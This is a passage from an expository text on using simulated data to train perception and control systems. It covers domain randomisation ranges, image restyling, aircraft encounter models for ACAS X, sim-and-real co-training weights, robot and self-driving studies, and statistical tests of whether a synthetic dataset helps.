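Engineers must vary only properties that are irrelevant to the right answer. *Unsupervised Feature Learning for Manipulation with Contrastive Domain Randomization* (2021) makes this explicit by separating a scene's relevant properties, such as an object's position, from irrelevant ones, such as its texture. When a property varies but the label doesn't depend on it, training encourages the network to ignore it. Tobin and colleagues' networks ignored colour and used only shape and size. Randomising colour in the same way for a traffic-light detector would teach it to ignore the difference between red and green.

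### Choosing the range

Varying a simulated condition over too narrow a range leaves out real conditions, while too wide a range makes the system overcautious. Suppose an automatic braking controller has to stop a car from 20 metres per second with a brake delay of 0.2 seconds, and cannot tell how slippery the road is. If engineers vary friction from 0.6 to 0.8 in training, and collisions carry a heavy enough penalty, the controller will learn to start braking 38 metres before an obstacle. On a wet road with a friction of 0.4, it would need 55 metres to stop and would hit the obstacle at about 11 metres per second. If they vary friction from 0.2 to 0.8, the controller will start braking 106 metres before every obstacle, although 33 metres would be enough on a dry road.

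Including the real value in the range doesn't guarantee good results either. *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (2026) compared four range widths on several control tasks. A narrow range often did better than none, but widening it could undo part of the gain. When the test conditions were away from the centre of the training range, wide ranges that overlapped them did not consistently beat narrower ones. In one task, spinning an object with a simulated finger, a narrow range that excluded the test conditions did well.

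Engineers often set the range by judgement. In *Shaping Laser Pulses with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), experts on the laser estimated one of its properties at 2, so the simulator varied it from 1.5 to 2.5. It is better-founded to calibrate first and randomise only what the measurements leave uncertain, as *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) advises for tasks that need precision. For the braking controller, that would mean drawing friction and delay together from the combinations that fit the measurements, because drawing each from its own range would produce many pairs that contradict the braking tests.

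Some methods adjust the ranges during training. OpenAI trained a robot hand to manipulate a Rubik's cube by widening each range whenever the hand performed well enough within the current one. In ten trials, the real hand succeeded six times on cubes that needed 15 turns and twice on the hardest cubes, which need 26. A controller can also learn to estimate the current conditions from the last few moments of driving or walking. This would let the braking controller use short distances on dry roads and long ones on wet roads, provided it had some evidence of the grip before the emergency.

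No range of parameter values helps if the simulator's equations leave out the relevant effect. Cha, Cha and colleagues (2026) show in *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* that changing a walking robot's simulated mass, friction or damping is mathematically equivalent to adding an extra torque at its joints. The simulator's equations limit the form this torque can take, so if they don't model springs, no combination of settings will make a joint springy.

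Cha and colleagues instead generated the extra torque with small, untrained neural networks that took the robot's state as input, using new random weights for each practice run. In a simulated test with springs added to the joints, a controller trained with ordinary randomisation stopped or fell, while one trained with the random networks walked at 0.36 metres per second, against a commanded 0.8. They then tested the controllers on a soft gym mat with a real robot, 180 centimetres tall and weighing about 100 kilograms. Every version trained with ordinary randomisation fell, and every version trained with the random networks got across. This is good evidence for the diagnosis, though in the simulated test the ordinary controller had walked too slowly even without the springs.

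### Image translation and generative restyling

Rendered images also lack effects that nobody modelled, such as worn asphalt, uneven paint and the grain of a particular camera. Image translation adds these by passing each rendered image through a network trained on real photographs. In a common design, one network restyles rendered images and a second classifies images as restyled or real. Training adjusts the first network so that the second misclassifies its output as real. Diffusion models add some noise to the rendered image and then remove it step by step, which replaces the rendered texture with texture learned from photographs.

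The labels still come from the original rendering, so they are correct only if every object keeps its place and shape. Rewarding the restyling network for fooling an opponent does not guarantee this. If real photographs contain more trees than rendered images, the network may add trees where the simulator had open sky. It could also blend a distant pedestrian into a hedge, leaving a box labelled "pedestrian" around leaves, or turn a post into a person with no label.

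Even a small shift can make a distant object's label wrong. The usual measure of how well two boxes agree is the area where they overlap divided by the total area they cover together, and tests often require at least 0.5. If restyling moves a pedestrian 20 pixels wide sideways by 3 pixels, the old box still scores 17/23, or 0.74. For a pedestrian 6 pixels wide, the same shift gives 3/9, or 0.33, which is too low to pass. Restyling is therefore most likely to make labels wrong for small and distant people, whom human annotators also tend to miss.

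Restyled images can also look right but be unsuitable. In the factory-inspection work that Sinha and colleagues describe, written prompts alone produced plausible defects that didn't match those of the actual product, so the researchers had to adapt the image generator to real examples. Its raw output also contained far too many very small defects, so they had to correct it with a filter. Sinha and colleagues favour using a conventional simulator for the geometry and labels, and a generative model to make the data look like the sensor's output.

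A gentler method changes texture without redrawing the scene. Any image is a sum of wave patterns, each with a strength (amplitude) and a position (phase). The phases largely determine where edges lie, while the amplitudes have more to do with style. *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues, 2026) describes PASTA, a technique based on the finding that the amplitudes of fine-grained patterns vary less among synthetic images than among real ones. PASTA randomly changes the amplitudes but keeps the phases, so the labelled boxes around objects remain valid. It significantly improved detection in real images, although the variety it adds is random and doesn't reproduce the texture of any particular camera.

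### Variation against visual realism

Restyling makes simulated images more realistic, while domain randomisation makes them more varied but often less realistic. Hofmeijer and colleagues reviewed work on object detection and concluded that more variation often improves performance on real images more than greater visual realism does.

TNO's own experiments support part of this. Heslinga, Fokkinga and colleagues, in *On the use of simulated data for target recognition and mission planning*, trained a detector to find four types of military vehicle in real photographs. They placed 3D models of a scout car, an armoured personnel carrier, a howitzer and a truck in front of 360-degree photographs of real places, and made 800 images of each. The full set varied these properties:

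| Property | Full set | Reduced set |
|---|---|---|
| Images per vehicle type | 800 | 100 |
| Background scenes | 100 | 4 |
| Paint and camouflage patterns | 3 or 4 | 1 |
| Versions of each vehicle | up to 7 | 1 |
| Equipment and configuration | half standard, half random | all standard |
| Horizontal viewing angle | any | 4 angles |
| Pitch and roll | varied | none |
| Distance from camera | 10 to 100 metres | 3 distances |

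They then reduced one property at a time, trained a new detector and tested it on real photographs. Every reduction lowered the score. In a harder task with 15 types of vehicle, training on a set with little variation gave a substantially lower score than training on the full set, even though both had 800 images per type. The full set still gave a score of only 0.338 on a scale from 0 to 1, which Heslinga and colleagues considered too low for practical use. Adding two real photographs per type raised the score to 0.559.

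These experiments show that variation matters, but they don't compare it with realism, which the researchers never varied on purpose. Every image had a photographed background and matching lighting. Results were also much less consistent with only one version of each vehicle, probably because some of the 3D models were better made than others, which suggests that the quality of the 3D models matters too. The review's broader conclusion rests on other studies, and several of the review's authors also worked on the TNO experiments.

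The case for realism is strongest where an effect hides the object. Ma, Bagoren and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Scaling Marine Perception with Synthetic Data*, trained detectors to find sea urchins under water, where haze weakens the light from an object and adds light scattered by the water. For each colour channel, their simulator computes

*I* = *J*e^(−β*d*) + *B*(1 − e^(−γ*d*)),

where *J* is the brightness the object would have in air, *d* its distance, *B* the colour of the water, and β and γ set how quickly the object's light fades and the scattered light builds up. If β is 0.3 per metre, only 22 percent of the light from an urchin five metres away reaches the camera.

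Ma and colleagues made sets of 1,800 simulated images with and without haze, natural terrain and distracting objects such as coral. They trained two detectors on each set and tested them on 179 real images. The scores again run from 0 to 1:

| Training images | YOLOv9 | DETR |
|---|---|---|
| Plain simulated scenes | 0.000 | 0.036 |
| With haze | 0.139 | 0.113 |
| With terrain | 0.014 | 0.366 |
| With distractors | 0.074 | 0.117 |
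| With haze and terrain | 0.148 | 0.404 |
| With all three | 0.341 | 0.301 |
| 1,800 real images instead | 0.793 | 0.838 |

YOLOv9 was almost useless when trained on scenes without haze, even if they had terrain or distractors. DETR gained more from terrain. Ma and colleagues suggest that YOLOv9 relies on local appearance, which haze changes, while DETR makes more use of a scene's overall structure. Making ten times as many simulated images did not help, and DETR's score fell to 0.180. Such a large drop suggests that chance considerably affected individual scores. The real training images came from the same stretch of sea as the test images, so the scores in the last row are probably higher than those detectors would get elsewhere.

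Realism and variation are also hard to separate here. The haze followed a physical formula, but its strength varied from image to image, and the terrain came from scans of real ground. It may be more useful to distinguish effects that change what is visible to the detector, which a simulator should reproduce, from details that should not affect detection, which a simulator can safely randomise.

How realistic simulated data must be also depends on the form in which a network receives it, as Heslinga and colleagues' sonar experiments show. They trained two networks on simulated echoes from two dummy explosives, mixed with real echoes from clutter on the seabed. The network that received the echoes as pictures of the seabed recognised the real dummies almost as well as simulated ones. The other received the same echoes as charts of sound frequency against viewing angle, and it did considerably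 worse on the real dummies than on simulated ones.

### Aircraft encounters from radar tracks

Realism also depends on how often each condition occurs, and aviation offers a good example of measuring this. Airliners and other jet transports collide in mid-air about once every 650 million flight hours, according to *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025). They fly about 75 million hours a year, so there is roughly one collision every nine years, which is too few to develop a collision-avoidance system from.

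Large airliners carry TCAS, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. TCAS projects both aircraft forward in straight lines and assumes that the pilot will respond after five seconds with a fixed acceleration. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) points out that radar recordings show pilots don't always respond this way. Over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002, TCAS told one crew to climb and the other to descend. The first crew followed the air traffic controller's instruction to descend instead, and the aircraft collided.

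MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where Kochenderfer and colleagues worked, developed the replacement, ACAS X, with the help of encounter models. These are statistical models of how aircraft behave when they come close to each other. Katz and colleagues describe how researchers built them from nine months of radar tracks covering much of the continental United States:

1. They searched the tracks for encounters and extracted variables such as altitude, speed and rate of climb.
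2. They fitted a Bayesian network, which records how the probability of each variable's values depends on other variables, to the start of each encounter.
3. They fitted another network to how the variables change from one moment to the next.
4. To create a new encounter, they draw a starting situation from the first network and let the second move the aircraft forward in time.

The dependencies prevent the model from generating unrealistic traffic. Suppose half of all aircraft fly high and half fly low, and that 90 percent of the high ones and 20 percent of the low ones fly fast. Low, fast aircraft then make up 10 percent of the traffic. If a simulator drew altitude and speed independently, 55 percent of aircraft would still be fast, but 27.5 percent would be both low and fast. For aircraft under air traffic control, the researchers also model both paths jointly, because a controller's instructions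 link them.

ACAS X replaces the TCAS rules with a table that gives the expected cost of each possible advisory in each situation. A near-collision has a very large cost and an advisory a small one, to discourage needless alarms. A computer fills in the table by working backwards from the moment of possible collision. If V(s) is the lowest expected cost from situation s, then

V(s) = min over a of [c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)],

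where c(s, a) is the immediate cost of advisory a, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that situation s′ comes next. Suppose a collision costs 1,000 and an advisory costs 1. If the risk without an advisory is 0.05 percent, staying silent costs 0.5, so the system stays silent. If the risk is 2 percent and telling the pilot to climb would reduce it to 0.1 percent, silence costs 20 and the advisory costs 2, so the system tells the pilot to climb.

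The probabilities in this calculation come from a simpler model than the full encounter model. The simpler model gives the other aircraft random accelerations and the pilot a random delay, so the result has to work across a range of behaviour rather than for one assumed response, as in domain randomisation. The calculation is feasible because a few numbers describe the situation well enough, including relative altitude, the two climb rates and the time until the aircraft meet. In 2012 it took about ten minutes on a desktop computer. A driving system that works from camera images has no such compact description, and its images include details of appearance, such as a pedestrian's clothing, that radar tracks don't contain.

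The encounter models supply the traffic for testing the finished table. The radar data determines how often each kind of encounter occurs, and the simulator can run each kind as many times as engineers need. Suppose 99 percent of encounters are routine, with a 0.01 percent chance of a near-collision, and 1 percent are awkward, with a 2 percent chance. Engineers can simulate a million of each to measure those chances precisely and then weight them by their real frequency:

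0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.02 ≈ 0.0003, or about 3 in 10,000.

If awkward encounters actually make up 2 percent of the total, the risk is about 5 in 10,000. Running more simulations would never reveal the mistake, because the error is in the assumed frequency of these encounters.

ACAS X has flown billions of hours in simulation, according to *ACAS X*, from the MGHPCC computing centre in Massachusetts. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) reports that, in Lincoln Laboratory's studies of large sets of simulated encounters, near-collisions were 17 to 54 percent less likely with ACAS X than with TCAS. RTCA, an aviation standards body, accepted ACAS X as the successor to TCAS in September 2018. Katz and colleagues still consider flight tests essential, because simulation may not capture the full complexity of real operations.

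The usefulness of an encounter model depends on how closely it matches the traffic the system will meet. *Processing of Crowdsourced Observations of Aircraft in a High Performance Computing Environment* (2020) notes that many older models did not cover how crewed aircraft behave where drones are likely to fly, so its researchers used new data from a volunteer network of receivers. The model's purpose also matters. *Method to Characterize Potential UAS Encounters Using Open Source Data* (2019) warns that encounters chosen to provoke last-minute avoidance may be unsuitable for testing a system meant to keep aircraft well apart. For new kinds of aircraft, there may be too few recorded flights to fit a model, and Katz and colleagues say that developers then have to rely on expert knowledge.

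## Training on simulated data, real data and mixtures of the two

A good simulator can generate as many examples as engineers have time to run, while real recordings are usually scarce. Engineers who have both can train a model on either kind alone or on both together, which is called co-training. In co-training, they have to decide how much weight to give each kind.

### The weight on simulated data

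Maddukuri, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim-and-Real Co-Training*, write the loss for a co-trained network as

L(θ) = α S(θ) + (1 − α) R(θ),

where θ stands for the network's parameters, S is the average loss on the simulated examples and R is the average loss on the real ones. The weight α lies between 0 (real data only) and 1 (simulated data only). In practice, the training program draws each example from the simulated set with probability α and from the real set otherwise.

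Because S and R are averages, α can be chosen independently of how many examples each set contains. Pooling 1,000 simulated demonstrations of a task with 20 real ones is equivalent to setting α to 1,000/1,020, or about 0.98. With α at 0.5, training would use each real demonstration 50 times as often as each simulated one.

A toy estimate shows what the best weight depends on. Suppose engineers want to know how long pilots take on average to respond to a collision warning. They have *n* real response times with variance *s*², and a simulator whose average response time is wrong by *b*. The average of the real times has an expected squared error of *s*²/*n*. The engineers can run the simulator until chance no longer affects its average, but the squared error stays at *b*². If they give the simulated average a weight of α and the real one 1 − α, the combined estimate has an expected squared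 error of

α²*b*² + (1 − α)²*s*²/*n*,

which is smallest when

α = (*s*²/*n*)/(*s*²/*n* + *b*²).

Suppose real response times have a standard deviation *s* of 1 second, and the simulator's mean response time is off by a bias *b* of 0.1 seconds. With 100 real response times, *s*²/*n* and *b*² are both 0.01, so the best weight α on the simulated mean is 0.5, and the expected squared error falls from 0.01 to 0.005. With 10,000 real response times, the best α is about 0.01, and the simulator reduces the squared error by only about 1 percent.

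Putting the best α back into the formula gives a squared error of 1/(*n*/*s*² + 1/*b*²). Adding the simulator reduces the error as much as adding *s*²/*b*² real measurements would, whatever *n* is. In this example that is 100 measurements, which halves the squared error when *n* is 100 but reduces it by only about 1% when *n* is 10,000.

A limited simulated sample is worth less than an unlimited one. If simulated times vary as much as real ones, an estimate from *M* of them has a squared error of *b*² + *s*²/*M*. 100 simulated times are then worth 50 real ones, 1,000 are worth 91 and 10,000 are worth 99. Adding simulated times cannot raise their worth above 100 real ones unless the simulator also becomes more accurate.

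A badly chosen weight can greatly increase the error. If the engineers have 10,000 real times and leave α at 0.5, the squared error is 25 times what they would get by ignoring the simulator. They also don't know *b*, and they need real data to measure it. In practice, people try several weights and test each resulting model on real examples.

In aviation, real training data is often scarce because regulation, safety and cost restrict its collection. Rüter's dissertation from the German Aerospace Center, *Training Deep Learning Models on Synthetic Images* (2026), therefore studies training on game-engine images for tasks such as finding a safe emergency landing site. Rüter expects the findings to apply to shipping and space, where real data is also scarce.

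### Robots that learned from both

The toy estimate predicts that adding simulated data helps a lot when real data is scarce, but only up to a limit. Wei, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Analysis of Sim-and-Real Cotraining Of Diffusion Policies For Planar Pushing*, found both effects with a robot arm that pushes a T-shaped block across a table to a marked position. A neural network, called a policy, turns images from two cameras into the arm's movements. A person steered the arm to produce the real demonstrations, and a planning program generated the simulated ones. The researchers trained more than 40 policies for the real robot and ran over 800 trials.

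When trained on 10 real demonstrations alone, the robot succeeded in 2 of 20 trials, and the best mixture of real and simulated data raised this to 14. With 50 real demonstrations, the best mixture raised the number of successes from 10 to 19. With 150, the robot succeeded in all 20 trials using real data alone, and adding simulated data made the results slightly worse, by an amount that chance could explain.

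The researchers ran only 20 trials per mixture, so picking the best mixture tends to overstate its success rate. But with 10 or 50 real demonstrations, every mixture they tried beat real data alone, so the improvement doesn't depend on which one is picked. Success dropped sharply as the weight on simulated data approached 1, which suggests that even a small share of real data is valuable.

Wei and colleagues wanted to find out which parts of the fidelity gap mattered, but they could not vary the gap at will with a real robot. They replaced the robot with a second simulator that had different lighting and more complete physics, which also let them test each policy 200 times. Success rose with more data from the first simulator and then levelled off. Only more data from the second simulator raised the level at which success plateaued.

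The policies' error in predicting the right movement on new examples fell roughly as a power law as the training data grew. By the fitted exponents, doubling the data from the first simulator reduced the squared error by about 18 percent, while doubling the data from the second, which stood in for the real world, reduced it by about 33 percent. Simulated data would therefore have to quadruple to reduce the error by about as much as doubling the "real" data. These exponents come from one task and one pair of simulators, and the curve seemed to flatten at the largest simulated datasets.

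The policy did 15.5 percent better when the two simulators had identical physics than when their physics differed by the smallest amount tested. Shifting the colours of objects did much less harm than changing the physics, but Wei and colleagues warn that centimetres and shades of colour have no common scale, so the comparison is loose. They also expect physics to matter less for tasks in which the robot grips an object firmly.

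When the physics differed, perfect rendering made the policy slightly worse, because identical images gave it no way to distinguish which physics applied. For example, if a block slides on for a centimetre after a real push but stops dead in the simulator, the right push depends on which world the robot is in. Adding an input that identified the simulator each example came from restored the lost performance. When the physics was the same too, making the images identical helped.

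Policies trained for the real robot had also learned to distinguish simulated from real data. Wei and colleagues trained small classifiers to identify an example's source from the network's internal activity. The classifiers were right every time near the camera input and 74 to 93 percent of the time at the last layer, just before the network produces a movement. On the real robot, the policy mostly moved as in the real demonstrations and relied on simulated ones in positions that the real ones had not covered. This would explain the plateau, since the real demonstrations leave only a limited number of positions for simulation to cover.

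Co-training therefore places different requirements on a simulator than training on simulated data alone. A network trained only on simulated data has to treat real images as if they came from the simulator, so every visible difference between the two sources is a possible source of error. Co-training adds real examples, from which the network can learn what such a difference means.

Maddukuri and colleagues tested co-training on more varied tasks, using a robot arm in a kitchen and a humanoid robot at a table. They had 50 real demonstrations per task for the arm and 20 for the humanoid. Their simulated scenes had the same kinds of objects and the same goals as the real ones, but weren't exact copies. The researchers also added simulated data that wasn't tailored to the real tasks. For the arm, this data came from an existing collection of kitchen tasks. For the humanoid, they created ten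 tasks that involved moving objects from one container to another.

Average success over six tasks rose from 45.3 percent with real data alone to 83.2 percent with all the data. Part of that rise comes from an outlier, closing a cabinet door, where success went from 10 to 100 percent. Without that task, the average still rises from about 52 to 80 percent.

The best weight on simulated data, α, was surprisingly high. For moving a cup, with 20 real and 1,000 simulated demonstrations, an α of 0.99 gave 95 percent success and beat an even split. Raising α to between 0.995 and 0.999 reduced success to as low as 60 percent. The drop is easier to understand from how often training uses each demonstration. At 0.99, it uses each simulated one about twice as often as each real one. At 0.999, it uses each simulated one about 20 times as often, so it rarely uses the real ones.

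Simulated data helped most clearly when it covered situations missing from the real data. The researchers removed every real demonstration in which the object started in the middle of the work area, then tested the robots with objects placed there. The humanoid succeeded 43 percent of the time when trained on real data alone, and 100 percent of the time when simulated demonstrations covering the middle were added. The kitchen arm improved only from 11 to 28 percent.

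### When simulation alone beat the mixture

More real data doesn't always improve a mixture. In *Zero-HLM*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) taught a humanoid robot three long tasks. In one, it carried a fruit basket, pushed a cabinet door shut with its foot and set the basket on a stool. The researchers reconstructed the rooms from smartphone images and steered the simulated robot through each task 15 times. They used software to vary these runs, producing 800 successful demonstrations per task. They then fine-tuned the same pretrained robot model on different datasets and ran 20 real trials of each task.

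| Demonstrations per task | Successes in 60 real trials |
|---|---|
| 100 real | 28 (46.7%) |
| 100 simulated | 26 (43.3%) |
| 800 simulated | 40 (66.7%) |
| 100 real and 400 simulated | 28 (46.7%) |
| 100 real and 800 simulated | 32 (53.3%) |

A simulated demonstration was thus about as useful as a real one, and simulation had the advantage because it supplied eight times as many. Surprisingly, the policy trained on 800 simulated and 100 real demonstrations had eight fewer successes than the one trained on the 800 simulated demonstrations alone. If the two policies were equally good, a difference of eight or more would still occur about one time in six, so the table is weak evidence that the real data did harm. It is somewhat better evidence that the real data brought no large benefit.

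A smaller experiment suggests that the images were the problem. The robot had to pick up a banana from the upper or lower part of a table. Yang and colleagues had 25 simulated demonstrations for the upper part and 25 real ones for the lower part. A policy trained on both sets succeeded in two of five trials in the upper part and four of five in the lower, while one trained on the simulated data alone succeeded in four of five in the upper part. The researchers then replayed the simulated movements on the real robot and replaced the simulated images with images from its camera. A new policy trained with these images and the same movements as labels succeeded in all ten trials.

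This fits the case in which the two worlds have the same physics, although it seems to contradict the finding that a visible difference can help. The simulated movements worked on the real robot once the researchers had adjusted the objects' positions, so there was little difference in physics for the network to learn, and the visible difference was only a hindrance. In the mixed set, it may also have misled the network, because every picture of a banana in the upper part of the table looked simulated. The evidence is weak, though, because there were only five trials in each part.

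Even the policy trained without real demonstrations depended on the real world, because the simulated rooms were copies of real rooms and the researchers calibrated the simulated camera against recordings from the physical robot. Simulation saved them the slow work of steering a real robot through each task. It also let them cover more conditions. With simulated data for new starting points and object positions, the robot succeeded in 69 of 100 real trials in those conditions, compared with 23 for the policy trained on the original real demonstrations.

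### Adding mistakes to recorded drives

The most obvious gap in real driving data is the lack of recoveries. Tian, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SIMSCALE*, filled it by altering recorded drives. They started from about 100,000 real scenes and used reconstructions to show what the cameras would have seen if the car had gone elsewhere. The altered path could end as far as 20 metres ahead of or behind the original position and 2 metres to the side, with the car's heading changed by up to 20 degrees. Other vehicles followed a simple rule for speed and distance, so they responded to the car's new position.

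A shifted camera view is useless for imitation without an example of what to do next, and no human had driven from that position. Tian and colleagues tried two kinds of artificial expert:

- The recovery expert searched a library of human paths for one that would bring the car back to where the original driver was a few seconds later.
- The planning expert was a rule-based program that knew the true position of everything in the scene. It was free to choose a path unlike the human driver's.

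The recovery expert yielded 147,000 simulated scenes and the planning expert 237,000. Training on the planning expert's scenes usually gave better results, and the advantage tended to grow with the amount of data. Tian and colleagues think that because the recovery expert always returns to the same human path, a network can learn only so much from extra versions of a scene. But the planning expert drove less smoothly, and comfort scores fell for some of the networks trained on its scenes.

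The benefit of adding simulated scenes also depended on the type of network. LTF, which predicts a single path, stopped improving once it had about as many simulated scenes as real ones, while DiffusionDrive, which can represent several possible paths, kept improving. If the car passes an obstacle on the left in one training example and on the right in another, a network that can predict only one path may choose one between the two, toward the obstacle.

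Tian and colleagues measured the results on two benchmarks. Each scene is scored from 0 to 100 by multiplying penalties for violations, such as collisions and running red lights, by an average of ratings for progress, safety margin, lane keeping and comfort. A serious violation can reduce the score to zero, even if the drive is smooth. The hard benchmark has 244 real scenes in its first stage and 4,164 rendered scenes in its second. The broader benchmark has 12,146 scenes, all real.

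The table shows how many points each network gained from the best use of simulated data. GTRS-Dense chooses from a long list of candidate paths, and the researchers tested it with two image-processing networks.

| Network | Hard, real stage | Hard, rendered stage | Hard, overall | Broad benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTF | 5.0 | 5.6 | 5.8 | 2.9 |
| DiffusionDrive | 0.8 | 6.3 | 5.1 | 1.7 |
| GTRS-Dense, smaller | 5.3 | 7.6 | 8.6 | 2.3 |
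| GTRS-Dense, larger | 2.1 | 6.9 | 6.1 | 0.8 |

The overall score is close to the product of the two stage scores, so it can rise by more than either. The largest gain, 8.6 points, took the smaller GTRS-Dense from 38.3 to 46.9 and came without either expert. For the simulated scenes, this version learned only to predict how the benchmark's rules would score each candidate path. Learning from scores this way did not help when the researchers tried it on real data without human examples.

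Every network gained more on the rendered stage than on the real one. The larger gain could be genuine, because the rendered scenes put the car in the kind of unusual positions the training was meant to prepare it for. But the networks may also have got used to the flaws of Gaussian splatting, which produced both the training images and the rendered test images. The smaller gains on real images don't have this problem, so they are the better guide to what a car would gain on the road, although no car drove in either stage.

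### Why the driving gains did not shrink

In the toy estimate, simulation is as useful as 100 real measurements and soon becomes irrelevant as real data accumulates. Tian and colleagues found no such decline when they repeated the GTRS-Dense experiment with 10,000, 20,000, 50,000 and 100,000 real scenes. With 10,000 real scenes, simulated data raised the hard-benchmark score by 22.4 percent for the smaller version and 12.1 percent for the larger, and the gains with 100,000 were about as large.

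The toy estimate assumes that real and simulated data describe the same situation. But logs contain plenty of lane-keeping and few recoveries, so it makes more sense to apply the formula to each situation separately. Suppose one real scene in 10,000 shows a recovery from a large drift, and keep *s* at 1 and *b* at 0.1. With 10,000 real scenes, there is one recovery, the best α for that situation is 0.99, and simulation removes 99 percent of the squared error. With 100,000 scenes, there are ten recoveries, the best α is 0.91, and simulation removes 91 percent. For ordinary driving, it removes 1 percent or less with either number of scenes.

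On this account, the gains would eventually shrink, but only after far more driving than this experiment included. A second reason, which the experiment can't separate from the first, is that Tian and colleagues made the simulated scenes from the real ones in a fixed proportion, so each increase in real data also brought more simulated data. Their result therefore doesn't show that a fixed simulated dataset keeps its value as real data grows.

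If simulation is useful mainly for filling gaps in real data, choosing the right scenes should matter more than adding as many as possible. Ruan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Closed Loop Dynamic Driving Data Mixture for Real-Synthetic Co-Training*, tested this with the same simulated scenes. Their software sorts scenes into 64 groups, trains a driving network and checks which groups the network handles badly. It then adds simulated scenes that resemble the failures and repeats the cycle.

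LTF scored 33.3 on the hard benchmark when it trained on 100,000 chosen scenes, and 30.2 when it trained on all 237,000 scenes from the planning expert. DiffusionDrive scored 33.5 with the chosen scenes and 32.6 with the full set. With 50,000 scenes, DiffusionDrive scored 32.4 when they were chosen the same way and 29.5 when they were an even random selection.

On the broad benchmark, where every image is real, training on the chosen scenes gave about the same scores as training on the full set (84.5 against 84.4 for LTF, and 85.9 in both cases for DiffusionDrive). This is still useful, since the chosen scenes made up less than half of the full set. But the software chose them based on failures in rendered images, and they gave a clear advantage only on the benchmark that is mostly rendered. The method also saves less computing than the smaller dataset suggests, because it retrains and retests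 the network in every round.

### Driving policies that never saw a human drive

Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, trained a driving policy entirely on simulated data (α = 1). They used self-play, in which a program learns by trial and error among simulated road users that are also learning. Their simulator, Gigaflow, can generate 42 years of driving experience per hour, and the policy trained on 1.6 billion kilometres, more than three times the distance Waymo's cars had driven without a human driver by the end of June 2026.

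The simulated road users in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* vary in type, how tightly they can turn and how well they obey traffic law. This is domain randomisation applied to behaviour, and it gives the policy practice with drivers who break the rules. The trained policy beat the previous best systems on three outside benchmarks, which were the simulator CARLA, the nuPlan driving benchmark and a set of Waymo recordings. It did so without the benchmark-specific training data that many of the earlier leaders had used to specialise in a single benchmark.

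These results suggest that a driving system can learn to drive considerately without human examples. The policy handled the human drivers in the recordings, although it had encountered none in training. It also made many mistakes in training, which gave it practice at recovering from them.

Tian and colleagues point out that self-play at this scale works with abstract descriptions of traffic, not raw sensor data. The policy receives the road layout and the other road users as geometry. If a camera mistakes a child for a post, or misses the child altogether, the error happens before the policy gets its input, and none of the three benchmarks would show it. The benchmarks also don't show how a real car would respond to the policy's commands on a wet road.

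Newer simulators render a camera view for each car, so self-play can train networks that work directly from images. Earlier simulators left these images out, but including them brings back the problem of whether rendered images are good enough.

### Testing whether a simulated dataset helps

The value of simulated data varies so much between tasks, networks and even mixing weights that engineers need a way to check a particular dataset. Tao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Should I Use This Synthetic Dataset for Training?*, propose tests that use as few real examples as possible. Engineers train one model on the real data alone and another on the real and simulated data together. They then test both models on new real examples and, for each example, record δ, the first model's loss minus the second's. A positive δ means the simulated data helped on that example.

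If researchers collect some examples, run a standard statistical test and collect more when the result is unclear, the test's stated error rate no longer holds, because each repeated test is another chance to get a positive result by luck. Fixing the number of examples in advance avoids this, but it wastes real data when fewer examples would have made the answer obvious.

Tao and colleagues instead treat the evidence as a gambler's money. The gambler starts with 1 unit and bets on each new example that the simulated data will help. If losses lie between 0 and 1, each example multiplies the money by

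1 + μδ/2,

where μ sets the size of the bet and may depend only on earlier examples. If the simulated data doesn't help on average, the bets are at best fair, and the chance of ever reaching 10 units is at most 1 in 10. Engineers who accept a 10 percent risk of a false positive can therefore stop and declare the dataset useful as soon as the money reaches 10. With μ at 1 and an improvement of 0.2 on every example, the money grows by 10 percent each time and passes 10 units after 25 examples.

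This test can be slow when a few examples have much larger losses than the rest, because the size of each bet has to allow for the largest possible loss. Tao and colleagues' faster test assumes that if simulated data makes no difference on average, positive and negative values of δ of the same size are equally likely. It flips the signs of the observed differences at random and counts how often the resulting average is at least as high as the observed one. If five examples all show an improvement, only one of the 32 possible sign patterns gives an average that high. The test works through the real examples in batches, carries its winnings from one batch to the next and stops when they are large enough.

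In a simulated task of scheduling data packets in a wireless network, the faster test identified 65.7 percent of the useful datasets after 16 test episodes, while the slower one had identified almost none. In another task, predicting radio signal strength, the faster test found 57 of 123 useful datasets after 50 test maps, while the slower one had found four after 400. Both tests kept false positives below 10 percent. Computers also generated the "real" data in these trials, for example through detailed calculations of how radio waves travel, so the experiments test the statistics more than the method's use in the field.

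In the radio experiment, whether simulated data helped also depended on how performance was measured. Of 196 simulated datasets, 123 made predictions of signal strength more accurate on average, but only 93 improved predictions of which areas would have good reception. A dataset could likewise help a braking system place boxes around pedestrians more accurately without reducing the number of pedestrians the system misses.

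The faster test assumes that simulated data can't make the model worse on average, which is a weakness that matters for safety. Tao and colleagues say that rejecting the test's null hypothesis is a strong signal of usefulness only when the assumptions roughly hold. Suppose a simulated dataset lowers the loss by 1 on 95 percent of real examples and raises it by 30 on the other 5 percent. The dataset raises the average loss, but 44 percent of batches of 16 examples would contain none of the bad cases. With any of those batches, the dataset would show 16 improvements in a row and pass the faster test.

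The slower test stays within its 10 percent limit here, as long as the engineers know the largest possible loss. Its bets must be so small that each improvement would add less than 2 percent to the gambler's money, so the engineers would need well over 100 examples without a bad case to approve the dataset. That caution justifies collecting the extra real data when a system's rare errors can kill someone.

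## Which failure cases each source covers

Simulated data helps most where real data has gaps, so engineers need to know which dangerous situations each source can supply. That depends mainly on whether anyone has thought of the situation and whether a crew could stage it safely.

Every source can supply examples of a stopped school bus with its red lights flashing. The scene is easy to describe, and a simulator can produce the most variations of it. A crew can also park a bus on a closed track, where real cameras record real lights. Ordinary driving logs will contain many examples too, because buses stop for children every school day. If the sources show a car behaving differently, engineers can repeat the case on the track.

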